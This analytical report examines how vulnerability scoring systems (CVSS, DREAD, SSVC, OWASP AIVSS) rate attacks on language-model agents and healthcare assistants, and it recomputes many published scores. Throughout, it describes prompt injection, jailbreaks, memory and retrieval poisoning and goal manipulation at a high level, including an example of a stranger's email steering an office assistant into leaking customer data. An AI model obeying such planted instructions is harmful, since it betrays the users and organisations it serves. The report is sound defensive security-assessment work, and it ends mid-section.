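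### More variation than the conclusion suggests

Pooling all 56 printed CVSS vectors gives these totals:

| Metric | Values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 55, Local 1 | 0.13 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 29, High 27 | 1.00 |
| Privileges Required | None 49, Low 7 | 0.54 |
| User Interaction | None 50, Required 6 | 0.49 |
| Scope | Changed 34, Unchanged 22 | 0.97 |
| Confidentiality | High 16, Low 31, None 9 | 1.41 |
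| Integrity | High 35, Low 2, None 19 | 1.12 |
| Availability | None 56 | 0.00 |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan say Attack Complexity is the only metric with relatively high entropy. They calculated entropy within each class of attack, where attacks mostly share an aim and so do similar damage. Confidentiality scores hardly vary among attacks that all steal data, but they differ between those attacks and ones that make a model misclassify text. Even within the poisoning class, Privileges Required (1.00) and Scope (0.95) had higher entropy than Attack Complexity (0.81).

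The final CVSS scores range from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 attacks rated Medium, 32 High and 2 Critical. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, compared with 0.6 for the DREAD scores. This wider spread is hard to reconcile with the study's suggestion that scoring systems with more general factors separate attacks better.

That suggestion rests partly on comparing entropy with the coefficient of variation, which measure different things. The coefficient also exaggerates small differences when the mean is close to zero. The study's highest coefficient is for the effect of evasion attacks on availability, where every rating is 0 or 1 out of ten. It is printed as 83 per cent, but recalculating it gives 58 per cent.

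SSVC separated the attacks much less. It recommended Immediate action for 47 of the 56, Scheduled for eight and Defer for one, so a team would still have to decide which of the 47 to fix first.

These recommendations also depend on how well the models applied SSVC. Mansour Bahar and Wazan first tested the models on nine known vulnerabilities with human-validated values. The models exactly reproduced seven of the nine CVSS vectors but only one of the nine SSVC vectors. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw, but only two of the eight SSVC mismatches involve the factor for current exploitation.

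The seven CVSS matches are not strong evidence either, because the vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may have seen the published scores in training. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026), which uses a language model to assess conventional vulnerabilities, lists this kind of contamination as a threat to its own results.

### Whether the order makes sense

A scale can spread attacks out and still put them in the wrong order. The class averages are a reason for doubt:

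| Class | CVSS range | CVSS average | Immediate under SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 6.9–8.5 | 7.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 5.4–8.2 | 7.0 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9–9.3 | 7.1 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 5.9–7.5 | 6.9 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 6.8–8.6 | 7.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Model inference | 6.8–8.6 | 8.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 5.3–9.3 | 7.2 | 7 of 8 |

Model inference has the highest average score. Most attacks in that class scored 8.6, while indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in the stranger's email, scored 5.9. But few companies with an office assistant would worry more about someone learning that a text was in the training data than about a stranger who can direct the assistant by email. Such a disclosure can be serious if the data are, for example, a clinic's patient records.

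CVSS did not force this order, because it allows a limited leak to be rated Low, which would have lowered a score of 8.6 to 5.8. The models instead rated the loss of confidentiality as High for all 16 extraction and inference attacks, so those attacks share two vectors that differ only in Attack Complexity.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports a very different pattern for agent skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Its average CVSS 4.0 scores were 4.5 for memory poisoning, 3.6 for prompt injection and 1.8 for data exposure. In the earlier study, the two classes that mainly expose data averaged 7.5 and 8.2. The two studies scored different things with different versions of CVSS, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, 1.8 is a surprisingly low average for flaws that expose data, and probably means that many of them scored zero. *SkillVetBench* explains that data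 can leave through a skill's instructions, which static scoring cannot model.

### Why so many attacks look alike

Some of the uniformity in the scores is accurate. People mostly use large language models over a network, so Network is the right Attack Vector for nearly all these attacks. The metric still distinguishes them from an attack delivered on a memory stick. Few of the attacks aim to stop a model from working, which explains why Availability is always None.

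A more serious problem is that CVSS scores vulnerabilities in products, while most of the 56 entries are techniques from research papers that weren't tested on any particular product. A scorer therefore has to imagine the system being attacked, and the choice of system affects the score. Prompt injection could produce an insulting poem that nobody else sees, which would score 0.0. It could also send a stranger the customer list, as in the office assistant example, where the version 3.1 score was 6.9 or 8.0 depending on how the planted note was rated. Many of the jailbreaks might not cross a security boundary, in which case they would get no score.

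Mansour Bahar and Wazan recommend that future scales consider the target's design and the sensitivity of its data. That is sensible, but an analyst who scores a named product already has to consider what data it holds. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also suggest including success rates, which would help in scoring an attack email that works one time in five. Finally, they suggest adding more levels of Attack Complexity. This would increase the variation in scores, but some of it might come from scorers disagreeing about where one level ends.

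Averaging the models' answers also made attacks look more alike. All 16 jailbreaks are rated Low for loss of confidentiality in the final vectors, although no model chose Low for any of them. For each jailbreak, at least one model chose High and at least one chose None, which averaged to Low.

The review may have added variation in other places. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for "objective and distinct" evaluations, and it changed several numbers. The new ratings may be better, but a scorer told to find differences will usually find some, so the changes may not reflect real differences between the jailbreaks.

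The three models gave identical CVSS vectors for only one of the 56 attacks. For three of the poisoning attacks, the models' scores were 5.9, 7.7 and 10. Across the study, two models scoring the same attack differed by an average of 1.5 points, based on scores recalculated from their vectors. The final scores of two different attacks differed by an average of only 1.2 points. Averaging brings the final scores closer together, so this comparison makes CVSS look slightly worse at separating attacks than it is. Even so, a one-point difference between two attacks means very little here.

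### Errors in the printed scores

Of the 56 printed CVSS scores, 52 match their vectors. The vectors of the other four all have Network for Attack Vector, Low for Confidentiality, and None for Privileges Required, User Interaction and Availability. The table gives their remaining values:

| Attacks | Attack Complexity | Scope | Integrity | Printed score | Correct score for that vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
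| Two black-box jailbreaks | Low | Changed | None | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| One black-box jailbreak | High | Unchanged | None | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| One white-box jailbreak | High | Changed | High | 7.1 | 7.5 |

The appendix lists each model's answers, which help explain the mismatches. For the first two jailbreaks, the models rated the loss of integrity as None, Low and High, which averages to Low. A Low rating gives a score of 7.2, so the mistake is probably in the vector.

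The appendix also lists a Low loss of integrity for the jailbreak scored 5.4, but that only raises the correct score from 3.7 to 4.8. A score of 5.4 would also require Scope to be Changed, a value only one model assigned. For the white-box jailbreak, the appendix lists Privileges Required as Low, which gives the printed 7.1.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan calculated the entropy figures from the metric values, so a wrong metric value affects them but a wrong score does not. Correcting Integrity to Low for the three black-box jailbreaks lowers its entropy in that class from 1.56 to 0.95, which slightly strengthens their case that the metrics vary little.

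Inconsistent averaging of the models' ratings matters more. When one model rated Privileges Required as High and the other two chose None, the appendix records Low for three white-box jailbreaks but None for five evasion attacks. Using Low in every such case would raise the metric's entropy for evasion from 0 to 0.95. It would also lower four of the evasion scores from 7.5 to 6.5, moving them from High to Medium severity. The three models gave two prompt injection attacks the same set of vectors, yet one attack's final score was 7.5 and the other's was 8.2.

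DREAD has a similar problem. Mansour Bahar and Wazan cite a coefficient of variation of 21 per cent to show that the reproducibility of prompt injections varies a lot, but the coefficient calculated from their ratings is 15 per cent.

These corrections are a good reason not to copy an individual score from the study into a company's list of priorities. None of them would make the 56 attacks look identical or show that CVSS ranks them well.

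### The two attacks closest to memory

None of the 56 attacks plants an instruction in one session for an assistant to follow in another. The closest are chat history tampering, which makes a model accept a false account of the earlier conversation, and retrieval poisoning, which misleads a model through documents it retrieves.

| System | Chat history tampering | Retrieval poisoning |
|---|---|---|
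| CVSS 3.1 | 5.9 (Medium) | 5.9 (Medium) |
| DREAD | 6.2 (Medium) | 5.8 (Medium) |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Medium | Critical |
| SSVC | Defer | Scheduled |

Chat history tampering and retrieval poisoning have the same CVSS score by coincidence. Tampering requires user interaction but no privileges, while poisoning requires low privileges but no interaction. CVSS 3.1 uses the same constant, 0.62, for both requirements when Scope is Unchanged. A team that looked only at the scores would miss this difference, which matters a lot for choosing a defence.

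The OWASP ratings are closer together than they look. Under the rules that Mansour Bahar and Wazan give, the ratings for chat history tampering should make its overall severity High. Retrieval poisoning is Critical only because its likelihood score is exactly 6.0, the minimum for High likelihood.

Chat history tampering is also the only attack in the study for which SSVC recommended Defer. Two of the three models found no proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works). But the researchers had accepted a detailed paper without published code as a proof of concept for one of the white-box jailbreaks. By that standard, chat history tampering would probably have one too, and the recommendation would change to Scheduled.

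Neither pair of CVSS values reflects how long the damage lasts. False chat history may affect a model only until the conversation ends, but a poisoned document can mislead it for as long as the document stays in the collection.

### Scoring an attack in a particular system

The CVSS score for retrieval poisoning depends on the deployment. If an attacker needs an ordinary account to add to a company's internal documents, the required privileges are low and the score is 5.9. If the assistant automatically reads public web pages, the attacker needs no account and the score rises to 6.5.

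Moia and colleagues take more account of such differences. They narrowed 2,217 search results to 198 papers and assigned a severity level to each threat. They consider scenarios such as chatbots, agents and systems that retrieve documents, and design choices such as where the prompts come from, which resources the system can reach and whether it keeps learning. Someone who knows a system's scenario and design choices has to guess much less when choosing CVSS values.

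Suppose an attacker can disable a company's assistant by making it produce long, useless answers until the monthly budget for tokens (the units of text the company pays for) runs out. If the attacker needs an employee's account, the vector is `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:H`, which scores 6.5 (Medium). If the company puts the same assistant on its public website without a login, Privileges Required becomes None and the score rises to 7.5 (High), although the technique and the model are unchanged.

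This variation is useful because the public assistant really is easier to attack. A study that scored "token wasting" once, without specifying a system, would have missed it. The example also suggests that a list of standard scores for attack techniques would probably be of little use to a security team.

### Do human scorers agree?

People also disagree about CVSS scores. Microsoft and the NVD scored EchoLeak 1.8 points apart. Gaps can be even larger for conventional flaws. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* cites CVE-2023-29578, which the NVD scored 8.8 and the security firm Snyk scored 5.5. These two cases don't show how common such gaps are or whether they are worse for AI flaws.

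No published test seems to measure how well human analysts agree on CVSS values for flaws in AI agents. The nearest evidence, on an easier question, comes from *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents. Three people reviewed each of 200 examples and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.775 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was only 0.505 on questions about how useful the agent's work was.

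Two language models judging whether attacks had succeeded agreed more closely, at 0.942. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so replacing human scorers with several models would not show which values are right.

Choosing a CVSS vector probably leaves more room for disagreement than judging whether an attack succeeded, because the analyst also has to decide which systems count as separate and how serious a note planted in memory is. In a proper test, several analysts would independently score the same 20 or 30 agent flaws, each with a description of the product, its data and its permissions. A separate group who knew the business would rank the flaws by likely harm. The results would show which metrics analysts disagree on and whether higher scores correspond to greater likely harm.

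The office assistant's team can do a small version of this with its own findings by having two people each write down a vector before they discuss it. If one chooses `PR:N` and the other `PR:L`, they probably have different attackers in mind and should settle that before averaging their scores.

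## Adding agent features to the score with OWASP AIVSS

The stranger's email has a CVSS score of 7.0. A flaw in ordinary software could have the same score, even though the office assistant remembers instructions for weeks and acts on them unsupervised. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a CVSS score to account for such features. OWASP publishes it as a draft, *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8*. Ken Huang, who introduced MAESTRO and is one of the AIVSS project's leaders, announced the draft in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026), dated 19 March 2026. Version 0.8 still seems to be the latest in early December.

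OWASP argues that an agent multiplies the damage a flaw can do. It gives the example of an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. This flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor by itself.

### How the calculation works

An AIVSS score starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't accept version 3.1 scores because that version records damage to other systems differently, so a team must rescore EchoLeak under 4.0 before calculating its AIVSS score.

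Next, the team scores the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if the feature is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The last two columns show the values for OWASP's own memory-poisoning example, worked through in the next part, and one reasonable set of values for the office assistant.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | OWASP's memory example | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
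| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | It has none, or they only read | They are broad and powerful | 0.5 | 1 |
| Natural language | It takes only structured input | Prompts directly drive its tools and planning | 1 | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | It follows fixed rules | Its behaviour varies a lot, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
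| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | It has one fixed identity | It changes roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It is part of a complex group of agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is static | It can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 1 | 0 |
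| **Sum** | | | **7.5** | **6.0** |

Two formulas turn these values into a score:

```
AARS  = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor
```

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount that an agent's features add to the CVSS score. It is a portion of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, roughly half for an agent with a factor sum of 5. The final score is rounded to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

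The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if neither is known. The default is 0.97. OWASP reasons that a demonstration is almost as bad as an attack because exploits for agents are often plain language that needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working exploit. This reasoning is convincing for the stranger's email, which anyone could copy and send, but less so for attacks that depend on carefully optimised wording, as the most successful ones in Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests did.

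The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00, because OWASP considers defences for agents to be frequently incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. To claim 0.67, a team must show that its defences are validated and consistently enforced under real conditions. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional. The project's members agreed on it among themselves and plan to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

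### The memory-poisoning example

In OWASP's example, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the document database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent starts leaking company data. This is an easier attack to prevent than the stranger's email, since the attacker needs privileged access to the database, and the CVSS score is only 5.8. The calculation is:

```
AARS  = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06
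AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00      = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9
```

Changing one input at a time shows what matters most to the result:

| Change | AIVSS | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | High |
| Memory lasts only for the current session | 8.7 | High |
| No memory at all | 8.4 | High |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 9.0 | Critical |
| No known exploit | 7.4 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 7.4 | High |
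| Strong mitigation | 5.9 | Medium |

Removing memory altogether lowers the score by about half a point, and removing only the memory that lasts between sessions lowers it by 0.2. These reductions are very small, considering that they come from removing what the employee poisoned. A careful analyst would close the finding, because without the database there is no flaw left to score. But a team that compares designs in AIVSS by changing only the persistence factor could easily conclude that memory hardly matters.

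Strong mitigation, by contrast, lowers the score by three points, almost as much as setting all ten factors to 0. A single judgement about the quality of the defences therefore affects the score about as much as the whole description of the agent.

OWASP's value of 1 for self-modification is also hard to defend. OWASP chose it because the agent "modifies its own knowledge base context" through retrieval, but the agent only reads the database, and the employee changed it. The scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0 would be a better value. That correction alone lowers the score to 8.4, the same reduction as removing memory.

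### Scoring the office assistant

With a factor sum of 6.0 and the default multipliers, the score for the stranger's email rises from 7.0 to 8.7. Some of the factor values are debatable. An analyst could call the assistant's context broad because it reads mail, web pages and notes, and its logs might record too little to justify 0.5 for opacity. Raising both factors to 1 takes the score to 9.0, which is Critical.

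AIVSS also might not correct the odd order of the CVSS scores, which rank the flaw that lets the employee read customer records outside her region just above the stranger's. If the ten factors describe the assistant, every flaw in it has the same factor sum, so with the same multipliers the formula cannot change their order. The employee's flaw then scores 8.8 and the stranger's 8.7.

If the factors describe each feature's role in a particular attack, the order can change. Memory plays no part in the employee's flaw, so persistence would be 0 and the flaw would score 8.5, below the stranger's 8.7. OWASP's guidance supports both readings. The scoring guide bases the factors on what the agent can do, but OWASP calls AARS specific to each vulnerability, and several examples give a feature 0 because the attack doesn't need it. Scoring each feature by its role in the attack is more useful for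 setting priorities. A team should choose one reading and write it down, because two analysts who read the guide differently will get different scores for the same flaw.

### Ten examples, two severity bands

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks for agents, all using the default multipliers. The last column shows the score each system would get with strong mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
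|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
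| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands from Low to Critical. The AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0. The number of Critical ratings rises from three to seven, and the other three examples are all High.

This matters because OWASP advises teams not to average the scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equivalent. It explains that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring how much worse one is than another. The advice is sensible, but following it divides these ten examples into a group of seven and a group of three. A team would learn more about what to fix first from the CVSS scores.

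OWASP also states that AIVSS can "significantly reshuffle the rank order of findings". In its examples, the only change in order is that cascading failures moves above identity impersonation. The order could change more if the findings came from very different agents.

The formula would produce high scores for most agents, not only for the examples, where they are expected because the risks are serious and no defences are in place. Even with a factor sum of 6.5, the lowest in the examples, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.9 or more is rated High or Critical. Higher limits for the severity bands would have been better. OWASP kept the CVSS limits for consistency, even though it warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable.

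The results make no sense at the bottom of the scale. The insulting poem that nobody else sees has a CVSS score of 0.0, so the gap is the full 10 points. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, the AIVSS score is 7.3, or High. OWASP makes no exception for this case, and its report template accepts a CVSS score of 0.

The same problem affects OWASP's advice on repairs. When the agent's features add more to the score than the flaw itself, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight. This is good advice for the office assistant. But OWASP adds that patching the flaw without such restrictions "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score, because the formula would rate even a repaired flaw highly, but a patch that works still stops the attack.

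AIVSS cannot raise a CVSS score that is already 10, the top of the scale. A flaw like Ruflo's with that score also gets a 10 under AIVSS, whether or not the agent has a memory that stays poisoned after the update.

### A mistake in the best example

Goal manipulation is the most striking of the ten because its score rises from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High). An attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP presents the increase as a case where the agent, not the technical flaw, is the main source of risk.

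But the CVSS score of 2.1 depends on a misreading of CVSS. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". The metric covers only people other than the attacker, and no one else takes part here, so the value should be None. That raises the CVSS score to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6, so the agent's features add 2.3 points instead of 5.0.

The tool misuse example has the same value. OWASP's earlier version, v0.5, explains that this is because the attacker has to submit the malicious prompt. With None, the CVSS score is 10.0, so AIVSS can't raise it. Once both examples are corrected, the ten AIVSS scores range from 8.3 to 10.0.

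### What the formula counts twice

CVSS 4.0 has metrics for damage to subsequent systems. When scoring these metrics, OWASP tells analysts to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The AIVSS factors for tools and multi-agent interactions then raise the score again for the same reach.

The tool misuse example clearly shows the overlap. OWASP rates the damage to subsequent systems as High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then scores the agent 1 for tools because the agent has broad access to internal code tools, 1 for identity because it can act as a developer on internal systems, and 1 for multi-agent because it is connected to agents in the development pipeline.

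The tools factor may still be worth keeping, because it could measure how easily an agent causes damage without further help from the attacker, whereas CVSS measures how bad that damage could be. However, the scoring guide doesn't make this distinction, since it bases the factor on the breadth and privilege of the tools.

In practice, the double counting changes scores little. The tools factor adds 0.06 points to the tool misuse example, which is already near the maximum, and 0.3 to the stranger's email example. The double counting matters more for flaws with middling CVSS scores.

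Non-determinism causes a different problem, because CVSS lowers the score for it and AIVSS raises the score. The stranger's email lost 1.3 points under CVSS because the attack works only some of the time. AIVSS then adds 0.3 because the assistant's behaviour varies. Both adjustments have a reason, since an unpredictable model makes the attack less reliable and the defences harder to test. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that it counts the same fact twice.

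### Equal weights

Each factor has a weight of one tenth in the sum, so the score for a memory attack gives equal weight to whether the agent takes instructions in natural language and whether it keeps them for years.

OWASP publishes a table showing which of the ten factors most influence each risk. For memory manipulation, these are persistence, context and opacity. The AIVSS formula doesn't use this table. An analyst could double the weight of the listed factors, but the result would no longer be an AIVSS score that others could compare with their own.

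Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody has data on which features lead to worse incidents. They are easy to explain and hard to manipulate. In v0.5, OWASP similarly defended the three-point scale as a way to make scoring repeatable and less ambiguous. The project lacks a test of whether the scores match actual harm.

The nearest thing to a validation of the scores is a December 2025 survey of the project's own contributors, which OWASP oddly describes as an external validation signal. The contributors ranked access control violation as the most severe risk, followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. In the ten worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score and critical systems interaction the seventh highest. The survey asked about whole categories and each example covers a single scenario, so the ranking and the scores could both be right,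 but the survey doesn't validate the scores.

The contributors gave the risks similar average scores, with a gap between the highest and lowest of 31 per cent of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", although its factors have no weights.

### How a score falls through the floor

With strong mitigation, seven of the ten examples score below their CVSS scores, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor" and the agent's features add to it. The supply chain example, in which an attacker takes over the whole machine, drops from 9.3 to 6.5.

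This happens because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS score. Since that sum can't exceed 10, no flaw can score above 6.7 with strong mitigation or above 8.3 with partial mitigation. Rating the defences as strong therefore keeps any flaw at Medium or below, even if the defences are actually weak.

Good defences can reasonably bring a score below the CVSS base score, as they do in CVSS itself when a company uses the environmental metrics. But CVSS requires the analyst to say which metric a defence changes, and a prompt-injection filter did not change the score of the stranger's email. In AIVSS the same filter could count as partial mitigation and lower the score from 8.7 to 7.3.

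OWASP's explanation for the limit of 0.67 is that no defence can fully remove the risk that comes from an agent's features. If that is the concern, it would make more sense to apply the mitigation factor only to the part that those features add:

```
Alternative = CVSS + (AARS × mitigation factor)
```

The memory example with strong mitigation would then score 7.8 instead of 5.9, and no score could fall below the floor. Defences against the flaw itself would go into the CVSS environmental metrics. This scoring change is not part of AIVSS, so a team that tries it should give the result another name.

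A team that keeps the official formula should report the score with and without mitigation. Otherwise, people who face a deadline for fixing Critical flaws have a reason to rate their defences as strong, since that lowers the score.

### What changed between versions

Version 0.5 used the sum of the ten factors directly as AARS and averaged it with the CVSS score:

```
AIVSS v0.5 = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier
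```

OWASP's reason was that the technical flaw and the agent around it are equally important. With the same CVSS score of 5.8 and a factor sum of 6.0, the memory example scored 5.7, compared with 8.9 now.

Averaging can make a severe flaw look moderate when the agent is simple. The supply chain example scored only 5.0 in v0.5, although the attacker controlled the whole machine. Version 0.8 fixes this by adding to the CVSS score instead of averaging. However, v0.5 spread the ten examples from 3.0 to 8.7, across three severity bands, which separated them more clearly than v0.8 does.

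As well as changing the formula, OWASP rescored the supply chain example. The scenario and CVSS vector are the same in both versions, but the factor sum rose from 1.0 in v0.5 to 6.5 in v0.8. In v0.5, OWASP argued that the agent was the victim of an ordinary software attack and that its abilities didn't make the compromise much worse. In v0.8, OWASP gave the agent the maximum score for autonomy, tools, non-determinism, opacity, identity and multi-agent links. OWASP's own scores for this example differ by 5.5 points out of 10, so other analysts will probably disagree on scores too.

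OWASP wrote that it had "adjusted" the v0.5 factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking". The v0.5 examples therefore aren't evidence that the formula ranks risks correctly, because OWASP chose the inputs to produce that ranking.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

In August 2026, five months after AIVSS v0.8 came out, Aviv and colleagues used v0.5 to score the 48 threats they had found in Google's protocol for shopping agents. They set the threat multiplier to 0.97, a value from v0.5, and assumed no mitigation.

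One of their threats is context poisoning, in which planted text changes a payment authorisation before anyone signs it. Its CVSS score is 8.3 and its factor sum 6.5. Under the two versions, the result is:

```
v0.5: (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97          = 7.2 (High)
v0.8: 8.3 + (10 − 8.3) × 0.65 × 0.97  = 9.4 (Critical)
```

Converting the score to v0.8 means assuming a value for the natural-language factor, which v0.8 added when it dropped the factor for goal-driven planning. Context poisoning had the full 1 for planning, and a shopping agent that acts on ordinary requests would also get 1 for language, so the sum stays the same. Even with 0 for language, the new score would be 9.2.

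The change is larger for replay, in which an attacker reuses a signed authorisation. If language gets the same value as planning did, the results are:

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | v0.5 | v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Replay with a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Replay with several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

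This mattered in practice because the eight High threats that Aviv and colleagues chose to demonstrate did not include replay, which would have been Critical under v0.8. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should therefore give the version, the CVSS vector and all ten factor values, so that readers can recalculate the score.

Version 0.5 also showed more clearly how the deployment affects the risk. The replay score rose by 0.4 points because several agents can use the same authorisation at the same time. In version 0.8, this adds 0.1 points because the CVSS score is already so close to the maximum.

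Aviv and colleagues also tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. Eight participants from universities and industry each chose all the CVSS and factor values for 15 threats, and the researchers calculated the scores. The severity band matched the original in 111 of 120 cases. Two participants who rated the same threat got the same band 92 per cent of the time.

That is encouraging, and better than the large gaps between published CVSS scores might suggest. But the researchers report agreement only on the final band, and Medium covers everything from 4.0 to 6.9, so two people could choose quite different values and still land in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the statistics that corrects for chance, was 0.80, with a margin of error from 0.52 to 0.98. The test also used v0.5, so it doesn't show how well people would agree under v0.8, where agreement might be even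 higher simply because most scores end up near the top.

### A scale that starts from the harm

AIVSS builds on a CVSS score, so any dispute about the CVSS score also affects the AIVSS score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed its own criteria for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, these are how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy.

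These criteria suit the cases that CVSS and AIVSS handle worst. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may cross no security boundary, so it would score 0.0 under CVSS. Under AIVSS, it would score 7.3 on an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, the same as the insulting poem. A scale based on what the attacker gained would score the weapon instructions far higher than the poem.

It would be less useful for the stranger's email, because the stranger gains a customer list rather than a new capability, and none of the three criteria obviously covers a note that keeps working for months. For that flaw, the team is better off writing out the ten AIVSS factors next to the CVSS vector. The factors are good questions to ask about an agent, even if their sum is a poor guide to what to fix first. OWASP is working on a companion method based on SSVC's decision trees.

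## Scoring whole attack paths and choosing what to fix first

CVSS and AIVSS rate one flaw at a time, but the company would rather know how easily a stranger could get its customer list and which control would do most to prevent that. An attack tree starts from the stranger's goal and works down through the steps that would achieve it. An attack-defence tree adds the controls that would make each step harder. The team can score the steps and combine those scores into one for each route to the goal.

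### Two healthcare studies

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, built such trees for the healthcare assistant they had earlier modelled with STRIDE. They gave the attacker three goals: interfering with medical care, leaking health records and cutting off access to records. Each route to a goal has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. In the prompt injection route, for example, the attacker might first steal a doctor's login and then send the model a malicious instruction.

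Their companion study from the same month, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, covers only the first goal and doesn't use CVSS. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two. Likelihood depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of hospital procedures an attack requires. Each risk gets the likelihood of its most feasible route. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored highest at 20, followed by corrupted medication advice (16), unauthorised procedures (12) and one patient's data leaking into another's session (9). Prompt injection was the most feasible route to the top two.

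The lowest-rated of these risks is the one most closely related to persistent memory. It received a 3 for impact because an audit can often reverse the harm. But someone has to notice the harm first, and by then a false entry in persistent memory could have affected many consultations. A hospital whose assistant has persistent memory might therefore reasonably rate the risk higher.

### How CVSS values become a path score

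For the CVSS version, Nagaraja and Bahsi matched each step to a published vulnerability that works in a similar way and borrowed its CVSS 3.1 exploitation values. If several vulnerabilities fitted, they took the easiest to exploit. These are their rules:

```
One step:             E = Exploitability in the CVSS 3.1 formula
OR  (any one will do): E = highest E among the alternatives
AND (all are needed):  E = lowest E among the steps
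Path score             = Impact + E of the path, rounded up
```

The OR rule assumes that the attacker picks the easiest alternative. The AND rule, which also covers steps that must happen in order, assumes that the hardest step limits the attacker. Impact is counted only once, at the goal, so a stolen login doesn't count as damage in itself.

The prompt injection path has five alternative preconditions: a hijacked account (2.84), a hijacked computer (3.89), a malicious user (2.84), a stolen key (2.07) and an intercepted connection (2.22). The highest value is 3.89, and the injection itself has the same value, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for a High loss of integrity gives a path score of 7.5.

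Another rule sets the Attack Complexity of the execution step by a vote among the preconditions. The step is Low if most preconditions are Low, and High otherwise, including in a tie. High complexity lowers the score, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative. Suppose a system has one easy way in and a path score of 7.5. Adding a second, difficult way in creates a tie and lowers the score to 5.9, even though the attacker now has more options. A team that copies the method should drop the vote and score each combination of precondition and execution step separately.

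### Why almost every path scores 7.5

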